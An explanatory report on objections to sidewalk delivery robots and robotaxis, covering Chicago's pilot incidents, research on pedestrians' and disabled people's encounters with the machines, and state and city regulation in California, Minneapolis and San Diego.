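The companies themselves reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025, over a combined total of nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago pavement, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprinted Chicago Tribune article. Their count and the petition's could both be roughly right, since the companies' permits require them to report injuries and the most common theme in the petition's entries was obstruction.

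### The 1st Ward says no to more

In early 2026 Coco and Serve sought to expand throughout the 1st Ward, which includes parts of Wicker Park and Logan Square. Daniel La Spata, who represents the ward on the city council, held an online meeting with both companies on 2 February and circulated a survey. In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) told residents that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with further expansion. He announced that neither company would expand in the ward, but he let Coco keep its existing area east of Wood Street.

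About 500 people replied to the survey, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*, so roughly 420 strongly disagreed. An average Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents. People who feel strongly are more likely to fill in an online survey, especially just after a contentious meeting, so a random sample might well have shown milder views. The survey is good evidence that several hundred residents objected, but a poor guide to what share of the ward did. It was also about expansion, so some people who opposed more robots may have been content with the existing ones.

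By contrast, Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was among the first to have the robots, told Axios in December 2025 that his office had received only "a handful" of questions about them in a year, some of them about crowding. His constituents may have minded the robots less, or they may have said less because they had no survey to fill in. The apparent level of opposition can depend greatly on whether an official asks residents for their views.

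La Spata's refusal kept additional robots out of his ward but did not stop Serve's fleet from growing elsewhere. The company has also sought support in other wards. Serve Robotics' *"Free Lunch on the Robots" Comes to Chicago's 6th Ward* describes an event ahead of the company's expansion there, where residents could question staff and see a robot decorated by a South Side artist.

### Broken glass and a crowded pavement

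On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later a Coco robot broke another shelter about two miles away. Nobody was hurt. Robertson said he was thankful that no child had been standing on the other side of the glass.

The two crashes looked alike on video, but the companies gave different causes in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors meant to back each other up had all failed at once. Serve changed its software so that robots slow down near shelters. Carl Hansen of Coco said his company's crash "was not a sensor malfunction". Dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter to get around a post.

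Both were execution failures, since neither company wanted to break a shelter. But the Coco crash also involved an ordinary norm that vehicles should stay out of bus shelters, even when the way looks clear, because people wait there. Hansen said Coco had since told its operators never to drive through shelters, "regardless of perceived visibility". He also spoke of reinforcing a protocol, so the rule may already have existed, in which case at least one operator had not learned it.

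Both companies agreed to pay for the damage, and Serve put up an advert at the repaired shelter showing its robot apologising for taking "breaking into the market" too literally. Hansen called Coco's crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian group, said the robots "should be sent packing" because no vehicles had been roaming the pavements and smashing shelters before they came. La Spata said that two crashes in seven days was "not great". Mayor Brandon Johnson, however, said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what needed to improve.

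Johnson has a point, because a trial is supposed to reveal faults. But the people waiting at bus stops had not volunteered for it, and exposing them to faults is easier to defend if the city publishes what it learns, as Robertson had already demanded.

On 31 August a woman running in Lincoln Park filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging the pavement. Coco told ABC7 Chicago that a "deployment error" was to blame (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Several robots had rerouted at the same moment while leaving their station for the day. Coco apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards.

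If that account is correct, the cluster was an execution failure that Coco fixed. But long before it, people had complained about crowding by robots that were working as intended. Ethan Venzon told Jordan in December 2025 that several robots at a time would wait for orders outside a Lincoln Park restaurant and take up much of the pavement. Better routing from the station would not prevent that. To satisfy Venzon, the companies would have to limit how many robots wait in one place, even if customers then wait longer for their food.

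### The cameras

Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and the company describes its video collection as "massive and growing", according to CBS News. Coco uses the video to develop software that can steer the robots without a human. Serve's robots also navigate with cameras.

On 9 October 2026 two customers filed proposed class-action lawsuits against the companies under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. This 2008 law requires a company to get written consent before it collects data such as face or hand scans. Oberoi reported in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face data* that the customers allege the robots scanned their faces and hands as they picked up their food, and that the companies kept the data to train AI and shared it with others. They seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each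 intentional or reckless one.

Both companies deny the allegations. Coco said it had never collected biometric data in Chicago, and Serve said its systems were not designed to identify individuals or create biometric profiles. The dispute is therefore about what the software does with the images, which an outsider cannot tell by looking at a robot.

The two plaintiffs are customers, but they also allege that the robots scan passers-by. A company can show customers a consent form in the app before delivery, but it has no practical way to get a signature from everyone who walks past a robot. If a court agreed with this allegation, the company would have to stop collecting the data or stop sending robots down the street.

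### What supporters say, and who doesn't mind

The companies mainly argue that a robot replaces a car. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ that people who want no robots should consider that their neighbour's burrito will then come by car or truck. Serve says cars carry about 90% of deliveries on the last leg to the customer. A pedestrian who worries about a 5-mile-per-hour robot might well prefer it to a hurried driver at the next crossing.

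The strength of this argument depends on how the food would otherwise have been delivered. Kashani has said that every robot trip means one less car trip, but that is an overstatement, because Serve's robots travel no more than a mile and a half, a distance that couriers in Chicago also cover by bicycle. Efrain Berrocal of Cut Cats, a cycle courier service, told the Sun-Times that the robots had not hurt its business so far, though he could see them becoming a threat. If most short deliveries go by car, the companies are largely right. Both sides have relied on assumptions about this, which the city set out to measure in 2022.

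Many people are indifferent to the robots or fond of them. Bayard Elfvin, whose security camera filmed the West Town crash, said "They don't really bother me", though he thought they had "some issues to work out". During the winter, passers-by freed robots stuck in snow, and Serve says people regularly ask it to name a robot after a loved one. In Philadelphia, where Uber Eats began using Avride's robots in March 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) photographed a man petting one after he asked whether it had a name. Harris liked the robots too, until there were more of them on her route.

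### Flipped robots and a kick

There is little evidence of vandalism against delivery robots, and no full count exists. The Chicago Tribune found two relevant entries in city records for 2025. In July a Coco robot was recovered from a canal, and in December Serve reported that three of its robots had been "flipped", two while standing still and one on its way to a customer. The records don't give a motive or show that anyone pushed the Coco robot into the canal.

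If all four were attacks, the rate was about one per 7,500 miles, compared with one recorded attack per 870,000 miles on Waymo's vans in Chandler. The comparison is rough because a robot at walking pace takes much longer to cover a mile and is always within reach of people on foot. The companies may also report a tipped robot more readily than Waymo's employees reported a thrown rock. With only four cases, one person could be responsible for most of them.

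Some damage to delivery robots may come from reflex rather than resistance. In April 2026, an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner. She kicked it by reflex, and it drove at her once or twice more. In a damage log, her kick could look like hostility to robots. Avride said the robot had been completing a turn and that the company had taken steps to make a repeat less likely.

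Gordon-Washington then spent about half a day and perhaps ten phone calls trying to report the collision. A state consumer office sent her to the city's parking authority, which does not regulate the robots. Avride had already reported the collision to the state transport department, as Pennsylvania requires, and it was the first such report there. No federal agency tracks these incidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told the Inquirer that a robot travelling mostly on sidewalks is not a motor vehicle under its statute. A low number of official reports could therefore mean either that few incidents occur or that few people persist in reporting them.

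### When the pilot ends, and what other places have done

CBS News has given two end dates for Chicago's pilot, "at least May 2026" and May 2027. The later date is almost certainly right. Coco's original permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025, and a council committee took up a two-year extension that month, according to *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (McDevitt, 2025). City officials have since given May 2027 as the end date, and the robots were still running in September 2026. The extension was unusual because the city had introduced the permits as non-renewable.

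The city has added a category for robot complaints to its 311 line, and two city departments review monthly reports from the companies. The city has not granted the pause Robertson requested, and there is no report of a council vote on what happens after May 2027. The programme lapses without a vote, so opponents benefit if the council does nothing.

Other cities acted earlier. In December 2017, when hardly any robots were in use, San Francisco capped permits at nine robots citywide and restricted them to industrial areas with little foot traffic. Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, after its accessibility advisory committee raised concerns about disabled pedestrians. Both cities avoided the crowding that Chicago residents describe, but they also gave up the chance to find out whether the robots would replace many car trips. Pennsylvania law, by contrast, classes the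 robots as "pedestrians" (Kingson, 2021, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*), which gives them a legal claim to the kind of space that people in Chicago say is theirs.

Some cities are considering whether delivery robots could help widen access to the pavement, through fees or shared data on its condition, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). This would at least give some of the benefit to the people who give up space for the robots. It would not help much on streets where buildings and parked cars leave no room to widen the pavement.

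In Britain, opposition has organised while delivery robots are still fairly rare. Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, called for a ban in October 2026 as trials spread to London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The charity's campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, makes a slightly milder request, asking councils to halt planned use while the government considers a legal framework. It says that half of Britons think the robots should not be allowed on pavements and that four in five think they could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians.

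The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because people can agree that robots "could" cause problems and still want them. Most respondents have also probably never had to step around one, so their answers are predictions, unlike the complaints of Harris or Jonas. Robertson's change of mind suggests that such predictions can be wrong in either direction. British campaigners have also wrongly listed Chicago among the cities that have banned delivery robots, in an appeal with the same slogan quoted in Feedbagel's *Campaign urges UK public to oppose legalisation of delivery robots on pavements*.

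## What do residents object to when researchers ask or watch them?

Most of the reasons given so far came from people who had already placed a cone, signed a petition or done something worse. Researchers have also studied residents' letters, interviews, and video of streets where people were simply trying to get past a machine. Letters describe what their writers mind but not how often it happens, and anyone watching a video usually has to guess whether the people in it minded.

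### What San Franciscans told the regulator

Nordhoff analysed 325 comments (2,283 sentences) that San Francisco residents sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023, mostly before its vote on paid driverless rides. Most commenters had encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, and few said they had ridden in one.

Nordhoff sorted the comments into themes by hand, listed keywords for each theme and then counted sentences with a guided topic model. A topic model is a program that finds words that tend to occur together, and a guided one starts from words the researcher supplies. A sentence counted towards a theme if it contained at least two of that theme's keywords.

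| Theme | Sentences | What one resident described |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with other road users | 76 | Two near misses with Cruise cars at the crossing by the writer's house |
| No eye contact, gestures or other explicit communication | 76 | A cyclist at a junction with nobody to settle who goes first |
| Congestion and blocked traffic | 52 | A bus stuck behind a stopped car for 20 minutes |
| Access for disabled and older passengers | 51 | Nobody to help an older rider in and out or with the seat belt |
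| Privacy | 42 | No way to avoid the cameras |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 | A car that stopped far behind the line, then kept starting and stopping |
| Lack of public engagement | 25 | Companies treating residents as "guinea pigs" |
| Energy and pollution | 21 | Cars driving around empty |
| Jobs | 19 | Taxi drivers who had not recovered from the pandemic |
| Public transport, walking and cycling | 17 | Fear of cuts to bus and subway services |
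| Liability | 16 | Cars that police could not cite for traffic violations |
| Safety benefits | 1 | A cyclist who felt safer around the cars |
| Illegal driving | 0 | A Cruise car that ran a stop sign |
| Lack of transparency | 0 | Companies that would not share incident data |
| Threat to humanity | 0 | Fear of living in a "Robot City" |

The numbers at the bottom of the table are low because of the counting rule, under which one keyword is not enough for a theme to score. Nordhoff quotes five residents who describe illegal driving, yet that theme scores zero. The sentence about the stop sign contains none of the theme's keywords, which include "run red light" and "illegal". Another resident saw a robotaxi park in a bus stop and wrote that this was illegal, but that is only one keyword. The paper also quotes eight people who support the cars, yet the theme for safety benefits scores 1. So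 the counts don't measure how many writers were for or against the cars.

Other counts may be too high. "Pedestrian" and "crosswalk" are keywords for missing communication, so a resident's complaint about cars creeping up on pedestrians in crosswalks could count toward that theme without mentioning eye contact. The theme is still real, since seven of the residents quoted under it bring up eye contact themselves.

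The table is useful as a catalogue of objections, but its ranking deserves little weight. The near-miss theme has four times as many sentences as the jobs theme. However, the published keywords for the jobs theme don't include the word "jobs". A resident who wrote that the cars "are taking away jobs" used at most one of those keywords, too few to count under the two-keyword rule. Nordhoff acknowledges that this rule explains some of the low numbers. The counts total 422, so more than four-fifths of the sentences matched no theme.

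The commenters were also self-selected, and they could read one another's comments before writing. Two of the quoted demands for incident data use nearly the same phrases, so one writer may have copied the other or both may have used a template. Some writers may have stressed danger because they expected a regulator to take it more seriously than lost wages. They also relied on different kinds of evidence. One had heard that the cars had killed some small dogs, while another stood at a junction and timed a car blocking it for ten minutes.

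To explain why people resist, Nordhoff proposes a framework based on perceived threats. How threatened someone feels depends on the person (age, disability, knowledge), the car (how predictable it is, whether it can signal), the consequences of its use, how other people and authorities react, and outside events. One blind commenter feared that a car might hit both the commenter and a guide dog on a crossing, while a sighted neighbour might not feel threatened by the same car. The framework explains that difference, but it doesn't distinguish real threats from imagined ones. Testing it would also require studying people who felt just as threatened but did nothing, and comments sent to regulators don't include them.

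### A car that stops without giving way

Several commenters complained that the cars stopped for no apparent reason or moved while people were crossing. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen found similar behaviour in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while trying out self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic*, 2023). They studied short sequences in depth and did not count how often each problem occurred.

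In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but the car stops next to them and stays for 11 seconds. The family takes this as an offer to let them cross and steps into the road. The car then starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

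*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) argues that road users treat movement as a kind of language, combining movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. On that reading, the car turned down the family's offer, made one of its own and withdrew it once they had accepted. The car had yielded by stopping, but nothing showed the family whether it would stay stopped. A human driver might have made the same mistake but could also have waved back.

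The video doesn't show why the software made the car set off again. This was presumably an execution failure, since no developer wants a car to start moving as children step in front of it. Nobody was hurt, so a count of collisions would not have included it.

YouTube footage is a poor basis for estimating how common such scenes are, because people upload what they find interesting. But fans of the technology filmed these cars and had little reason to make them look bad. The San Francisco letters contain the same complaint, which makes it somewhat more credible, since the letters and footage came from people with very different attitudes to the cars.

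### Whether newer cars still hesitate

The footage and the letters date from 2023 or earlier, and the software has changed a great deal since. Brown has kept filming in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes cars that still struggle at four-way junctions, where drivers have to work out who arrived first. A self-driving car stops and takes a long time to go. Sometimes it sets off at the same moment as another car, then stops again. The other driver can't tell whether it is going.

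Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues in the same article that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Stopping also sends a message to everyone nearby, and it can create a new problem. Engineers usually treat stopping as the safe fallback for a vehicle that can't continue, and call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) calls for rethinking this idea. Its examples include a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine at a Hollywood junction in 2025 and Waymo cars that Austin police moved out of the way during severe weather the same year.

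Passengers notice the caution too. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) draws on late-2025 interviews with 18 people who had recently taken robotaxis in Chinese cities, and on 22 rides by the researchers. Over-cautious driving was among the most prominent complaints, and some passengers were troubled that the cars did not follow human driving norms. Others felt safer because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law. All 18 were in their teens or twenties and had chosen to ride, so their answers are weak evidence of what bystanders think.

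Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* summarises a test in which columnist Geoffrey Fowler found that Waymo's cars did not always stop for him at a crosswalk. Some of his friends thought the cars were too careful on quiet streets, and others too aggressive around schools. Waymo did not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians.

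Timing problems have therefore persisted in cars newer than those San Franciscans wrote about in 2023. None of this work measures how often they occur per mile or per junction, so whether they have become rarer is unknown. Developers also can't fix them simply by making the cars drive more assertively, because that would please the driver waiting behind but alarm the parent at the school gate.

### The people who step aside for robots

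Researchers studying robots on pavements have mostly watched what pedestrians do. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, over three days between August 2022 and March 2023. They recorded about 12 hours of video, partly by ordering deliveries and following the robots from shop to drop-off. Pelikan also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn.

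Few people paid the robots much attention. A pair walking side by side would fall into single file, or someone would twist sideways and lift a bag to fit between a robot and a lamppost. A restaurant worker unloading food pulled his trolley in and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. This work, which the researchers call accommodation, helped the robots get through.

Pedestrians could not always anticipate a robot's movements. In one sequence, a pedestrian walks behind a robot, adjusting to its speed. The robot crosses some markings on the ground and brakes so hard that its back wheels leave the pavement, though there is no obstacle a person could see. The pedestrian stops abruptly, with an arm out for balance. When the robot moves off, the pedestrian tries to pass it on the left, but only gets away from it once it stops again at a crossing. Pelikan and colleagues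 saw many such moments and experienced some themselves.

A window cleaner in the same footage sees a robot coming, stops work and makes room. The robot slows down, where a person would probably have hurried through. "Come on, then," the cleaner says, perhaps to the researcher filming, then "hurry up", and gives the robot a little kick. The kick looks more like impatience than vandalism, since the cleaner had stopped work to let the robot pass, but a damage log could record it as vandalism, as it could Li Gordon-Washington's kick in Philadelphia.

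Pelikan and colleagues conclude that "accommodation does not imply acceptance", and they are right that a company shouldn't assume that everyone who steps aside is content. Stepping aside doesn't imply an objection either, since people routinely make room for prams and postal workers without resenting them. The video shows who bears the inconvenience, but the researchers would have had to ask those people to find out whether they thought it unfair.

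Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, found the same lopsided pattern in Seoul, where people consistently gave way and the robots rarely did. Instead, the robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recording asking people to let them pass. Cheon and Shin spent a week walking alongside robots at each of two sites, where the robots had been running for more than a year and were no longer a novelty. At the busier site, people walked fast with their eyes ahead and often noticed a knee-high robot only at the last moment. Cheon and Shin present these findings as partial because their paper is mainly about the method.

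Researchers can count such adjustments. For *Navigating Shared Space*, a preliminary study in West Hollywood, a researcher watched 25 encounters with Serve's robots and noted when pedestrians changed path or speed or moved closer to the street. That sample is too small to show reliably how often pedestrians adjust, but a company could collect the same data from its robots' cameras.

### When stepping aside is hard

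Most pedestrians lose only a second or so when they give way to a robot, but a wheelchair user may have to leave the pavement. *The Robot in Our Path* reports on interviews with ten people with motor disabilities, who described the manoeuvres they would need to get past a robot. They doubted that robots would make as much allowance for them as for people on foot.

In a larger follow-up, *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and showed them videos and pictures of robots. One woman who uses a manual wheelchair imagined meeting a robot where trees and bricks narrowed the pavement. She would have to go down off the pavement and wasn't sure she could get back up. Nine others had similar worries. Some said they would back up, and others said they would move onto the grass, where a wheelchair can sink after rain.

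Three interviewees pointed out that a robot that stops to let people pass may stop right where a wheelchair user is heading. The user then has to steer around it, which takes effort and precision in a manual chair. The robot does what its developer intended, but the developer was thinking of someone who can sidestep. This is an unusually clear case of an omitted interest, and a robot that stopped more reliably would make the problem worse.

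These people were not generally hostile to robots. Although 14 of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement, 80% were interested in using delivery robots. However, they were responding to imagined encounters.

At least one such encounter has happened. A doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh when she found a Starship robot in the way, according to her account carried by NCDJ, a disability journalism organisation. Han and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident. The robot had stopped on the kerb ramp, the short slope she needed to get off the road. After she posted about it online, the company briefly withdrew the robot. Other people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her.

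A man with cerebral palsy met a similar reaction online after a collision with a delivery robot in September 2025. The operator promised to improve its robots' navigation, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). A comment taking the robot's side drew more than 2,900 likes, and other commenters accused him of colliding on purpose or wanting a payout. He said he had only wanted to get from one place to another safely. Such replies give other disabled pedestrians a reason not to report incidents publicly, so they may have more problems than their public complaints suggest.

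### Which objections a developer could answer

Many of the objections concern how the machines move. Four of Nordhoff's themes (conflict, communication, unpredictability and congestion) account for 230 of the 422 matches, though the keyword problems affect that count too. Much of what the researchers filmed also concerns movement. A developer could make a car stay put once people have started to cross, or stop a robot from braking hard for markings on the ground. These fixes may be difficult to engineer, but the company and the bystanders want the same result.

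Eye contact is a harder case. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians* (Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch, 2021) describes several substitutes that designers have tried, including light patterns, crossings projected onto the road and artificial eyes that follow a pedestrian. These might satisfy a cyclist who needs to know who goes first, but they would not satisfy the San Franciscan who wanted someone to yell at. The paper also suggests that people could be more accepting of cars that express emotions. If so, a friendly face might reduce complaints about a car that still sets off while people are crossing, and its developer would have less warning of the problem.

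To resolve some objections, a developer would have to change its priorities. A company could keep robots off kerb ramps, design cars that wheelchair users can board, delete video sooner or cut the miles its cars drive empty, but each change may take time or money, or leave it with less data. Han and colleagues interviewed eight robotics practitioners, who said that problems often arise because companies address accessibility only after something has gone wrong.

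Some people object to lost jobs, private profit from public streets, the lack of consent, or money going to cars instead of buses, and no change in driving would answer these objections. Pelikan expects more conflict where robots threaten jobs or appear where people have not chosen to have them. According to Linköping University (2024), she thinks more considerate robots would be only a small step in those cases. Researchers who analysed 274 encounters with two trash-barrel robots in a public space found that people responded to the idea of using robots as bins and to its social implications, as well as to what the robots did. People also wanted to know more about the deployment, because the answers would have changed how they treated the robots.

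## Who decides whether robotaxis may operate, and must residents agree?

People who object to being part of a trial, or to losing work because of one, need somebody with the power to stop it or set its terms. In California, a city council can do little more than write to the state, even though the city closes the roads and runs the fire engines.

### Why Californian cities don't license robotaxis

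In California, the state decides whether robotaxis may operate, as Rubio-Cornejo (2025) explained to the Los Angeles council in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company needs two state permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets safety standards for the vehicles and decides whether a company may test or deploy them. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Cities cannot issue their own permits or set operating requirements because of preemption, a rule of law by which a state or national government bars cities from regulating a matter themselves. Airports are an exception, because they can make rules for commercial vehicles on their own property.

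One argument for letting a state agency decide is that trips cross city boundaries. By September 2025 Waymo's Los Angeles service covered about 120 square miles, including Beverly Hills, Culver City, Inglewood and Santa Monica, which are separate cities. If each city set its own operating hours, a ride that began legally could become illegal when it entered the next city. A state agency can also employ specialists whom a small city couldn't afford.

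The arrangement leaves cities short of information, though. Los Angeles tells Waymo about road closures and asks it to keep cars out of certain areas during events, but Rubio-Cornejo said the transport department could not confirm that the company fully complied. The department also wanted data on where the cars go, how fast they drive and how long they sit idle. It already uses a data-sharing system to regulate taxis, but robotaxi companies don't have to take part. If a resident complains about idling robotaxis, the city may therefore have no records to check the complaint against.

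Cities have tried to change the law. A bill in the 2023–2024 session, SB 915, would have let cities with more than 250,000 people pass their own robotaxi ordinances, but its author withdrew it. In April 2026, a resolution published by the City of Los Angeles (2026) supported a more modest bill, SB 1246. That bill would not have let cities refuse robotaxis, but it proposed penalties of up to $10,000, payable to the local government, for each vehicle that obstructed an emergency operation.

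### What San Francisco asked for in 2023

On 12 December 2022, Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo could already offer such rides for free, and Cruise could already charge for them at night in parts of the city, according to the Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). The dispute was formally largely about fares, but a company that can charge has much more reason to run a large fleet. The City of San Francisco later complained that Cruise's approval set no limit on fleet size.

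The city asked for limits on driverless cars, not a ban. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records that two transport agencies and the Mayor's Office of Disability wanted the cars kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, with the fleet growing in fixed steps. They also asked for new measures of whether the cars were ready, at least 30 days for the public to review the data before any expansion, and public reports on unplanned stops.

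The city acknowledged that most of the traffic-blocking incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo. It lacked the data to tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or simply drove less. This weakened its case against Waymo in particular but was a good argument for releasing the data.

Commission staff decided the city's filing was not a proper protest. Under the Commission's rules, a protest cannot reopen an earlier order or rest purely on policy objections, and a 2020 order had already set the requirements for driverless service. Staff instead treated the filing as a "response" and checked Waymo's application against the order. Waymo had everything the order required: a DMV permit, 30 days of operation by at least one representative car, a plan for getting passengers' consent and a reasonable plan for their safety.

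In comments on Cruise's parallel application, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, objected that the Commission had adopted the order long before driverless cars operated in San Francisco, when the problems the city was now documenting were not yet apparent. This objection is serious, but if opponents could reopen the rules whenever a company applied, no applicant would know what it had to do.

The order also had a gap affecting bystanders. The Commission's four goals for its robotaxi programme were passenger safety, access to the technology's benefits, better transport options and lower emissions. None covers pedestrians or firefighters, although the Commission has a wider legal duty to promote public safety. A company could meet these goals without showing that its cars kept out of the way of fire engines. The regulator's own rules seem to omit bystanders' interests, as a developer's aims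 can.

On 10 August 2023, the Commission approved both applications by three votes to one after six and a half hours of public comment (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). It acknowledged first responders' concerns and promised to consider them when it next revised its rules. Commissioner John Reynolds said there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer.

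San Francisco moved to put on hold the California Public Utilities Commission's approvals for Waymo and Cruise to collect fares (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). The city argued that the Commission had "abused its discretion", according to Local News Matters. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson, who counted at least 55 disruptive incidents in 2023, said the decision let the industry expand without solving the underlying problems. Waymo kept its approval, but the DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October.

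Waymo had argued that cities could deal with traffic disruption through ordinary enforcement. Residents told the Commission that police could not ticket a car with no driver, which made Waymo's argument less convincing.

### A monitor in every car in Minneapolis

Minnesota had no state law on self-driving cars in 2026. Legislators from both parties wanted one, but their bills failed that spring amid disagreement about safety and the local economy. MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) also reports that it was unclear whether cities had the authority to regulate the cars. Waymo had been testing in Minneapolis since the previous winter, with people behind the wheel and no paying customers.

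Four Minneapolis council members proposed that every robotaxi carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The company would have to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day (Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October, seven members voted to override him, two short of the nine needed (MPR News (2026), in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*), and five voted against (CBS News, in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

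Frey's spokesperson had called the ordinance "a back door ban", and Waymo called it a "de facto ban". It was not strictly a ban, since Waymo was already running cars in the city with people in them, but the cost of monitors would have removed much of the reason to run a robotaxi. Waymo had one remote worker for 43 cars, which would have needed 43 monitors under the ordinance.

Frey also thought the ordinance would be "a bait for the state" to take the power to regulate away from cities. State preemption already limits what councils can do in California, while in Minnesota the prospect of preemption was an argument against the council using whatever power it had. Frey wanted the state to take the lead. Until it does, Minnesota has no equivalent of the two Californian agencies that decide whether robotaxis are ready.

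### San Diego asks for a say

San Diego's politicians were bound by California's rules, so they mostly made requests. In January 2026 the region's transit board voted 12–1 to oppose expanding driverless services without local oversight. According to Times of San Diego (2026), the board urged the state to restore "the right of communities to vote" on whether the cars could operate. It also planned to file formal protests with both state agencies and sought to keep robotaxis from serving the airport. The airport was the most promising target because airports can set their own terms.

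The proposal came from the board's taxi committee, whose chair, council member Sean Elo-Rivera, complained that robotaxi companies faced only "a 20-day desk review". Twenty days is the Commission's standard period for protests, but the Commission took eight months to decide Waymo's San Francisco application. The president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego called for a real debate before the city handed over its streets. The San Diego Seniors Community Foundation called the vote "deeply disappointing", because more residents are growing old at home and will need transport.

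In March, San Diego's accessibility board sent a list of conditions (City of San Diego, 2026). Waymo would have to show that it met accessibility standards before operating on a large scale and set up a hotline for disabled customers. The board also wanted annual reports on complaints and regular public audits. A company could meet all of these conditions and still run its cars.

On 14 September, the San Diego city council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026)). The resolution also sought protection for workers whom automation might displace and supported a federal bill on coordination between robotaxi companies and emergency services (KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026)). Council members Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert promoted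 the resolution alongside transport workers and labour leaders. Robotaxis had recently made headlines for impeding first responders (Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026)).

San Diego's resolution could not take any cars off the road, so a member with doubts had little reason to oppose it. In Minneapolis, members were voting on a rule that might have kept Waymo out. The two votes therefore don't show that San Diego was more hostile to robotaxis than Minneapolis.

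California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. After the ban and an incident at one of the city's trolley stations, San Diego transport officials renewed their call for local control (Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The ban is evidence that a state regulator will act against a company it has licensed, but San Diego could not have imposed a similar restriction around its own trolley stations.

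### Safety arguments and job arguments

The disputes in these cities involve claims about both how the cars behave and who loses work. The terms of each measure give some idea of the balance between these concerns.

| Measure | Safety, access or data | Jobs | Prominent backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's protest, 2023 | Gradual expansion, readiness measures, reports on stops | None | Two transport agencies, Mayor's Office of Disability | Commission approved both companies, 3–1 |
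| San Diego transit board, January 2026 | Local oversight | Concern about unfair competition for drivers | Taxi committee, taxi workers' union | Passed 12–1; cannot bind the state |
| San Diego council, September 2026 | Emergency coordination | Protection for displaced workers | Two council sponsors, labour leaders | Passed unanimously; cannot bind the state |
| Minneapolis ordinance, October 2026 | Monitor who can steer and brake | Monitor's job and minimum wage | Progressive council members | Mayor vetoed it; override failed 7–5 |
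| St Paul study, October 2026 | Safety and data-sharing | Worker protections | City council | Adopted |

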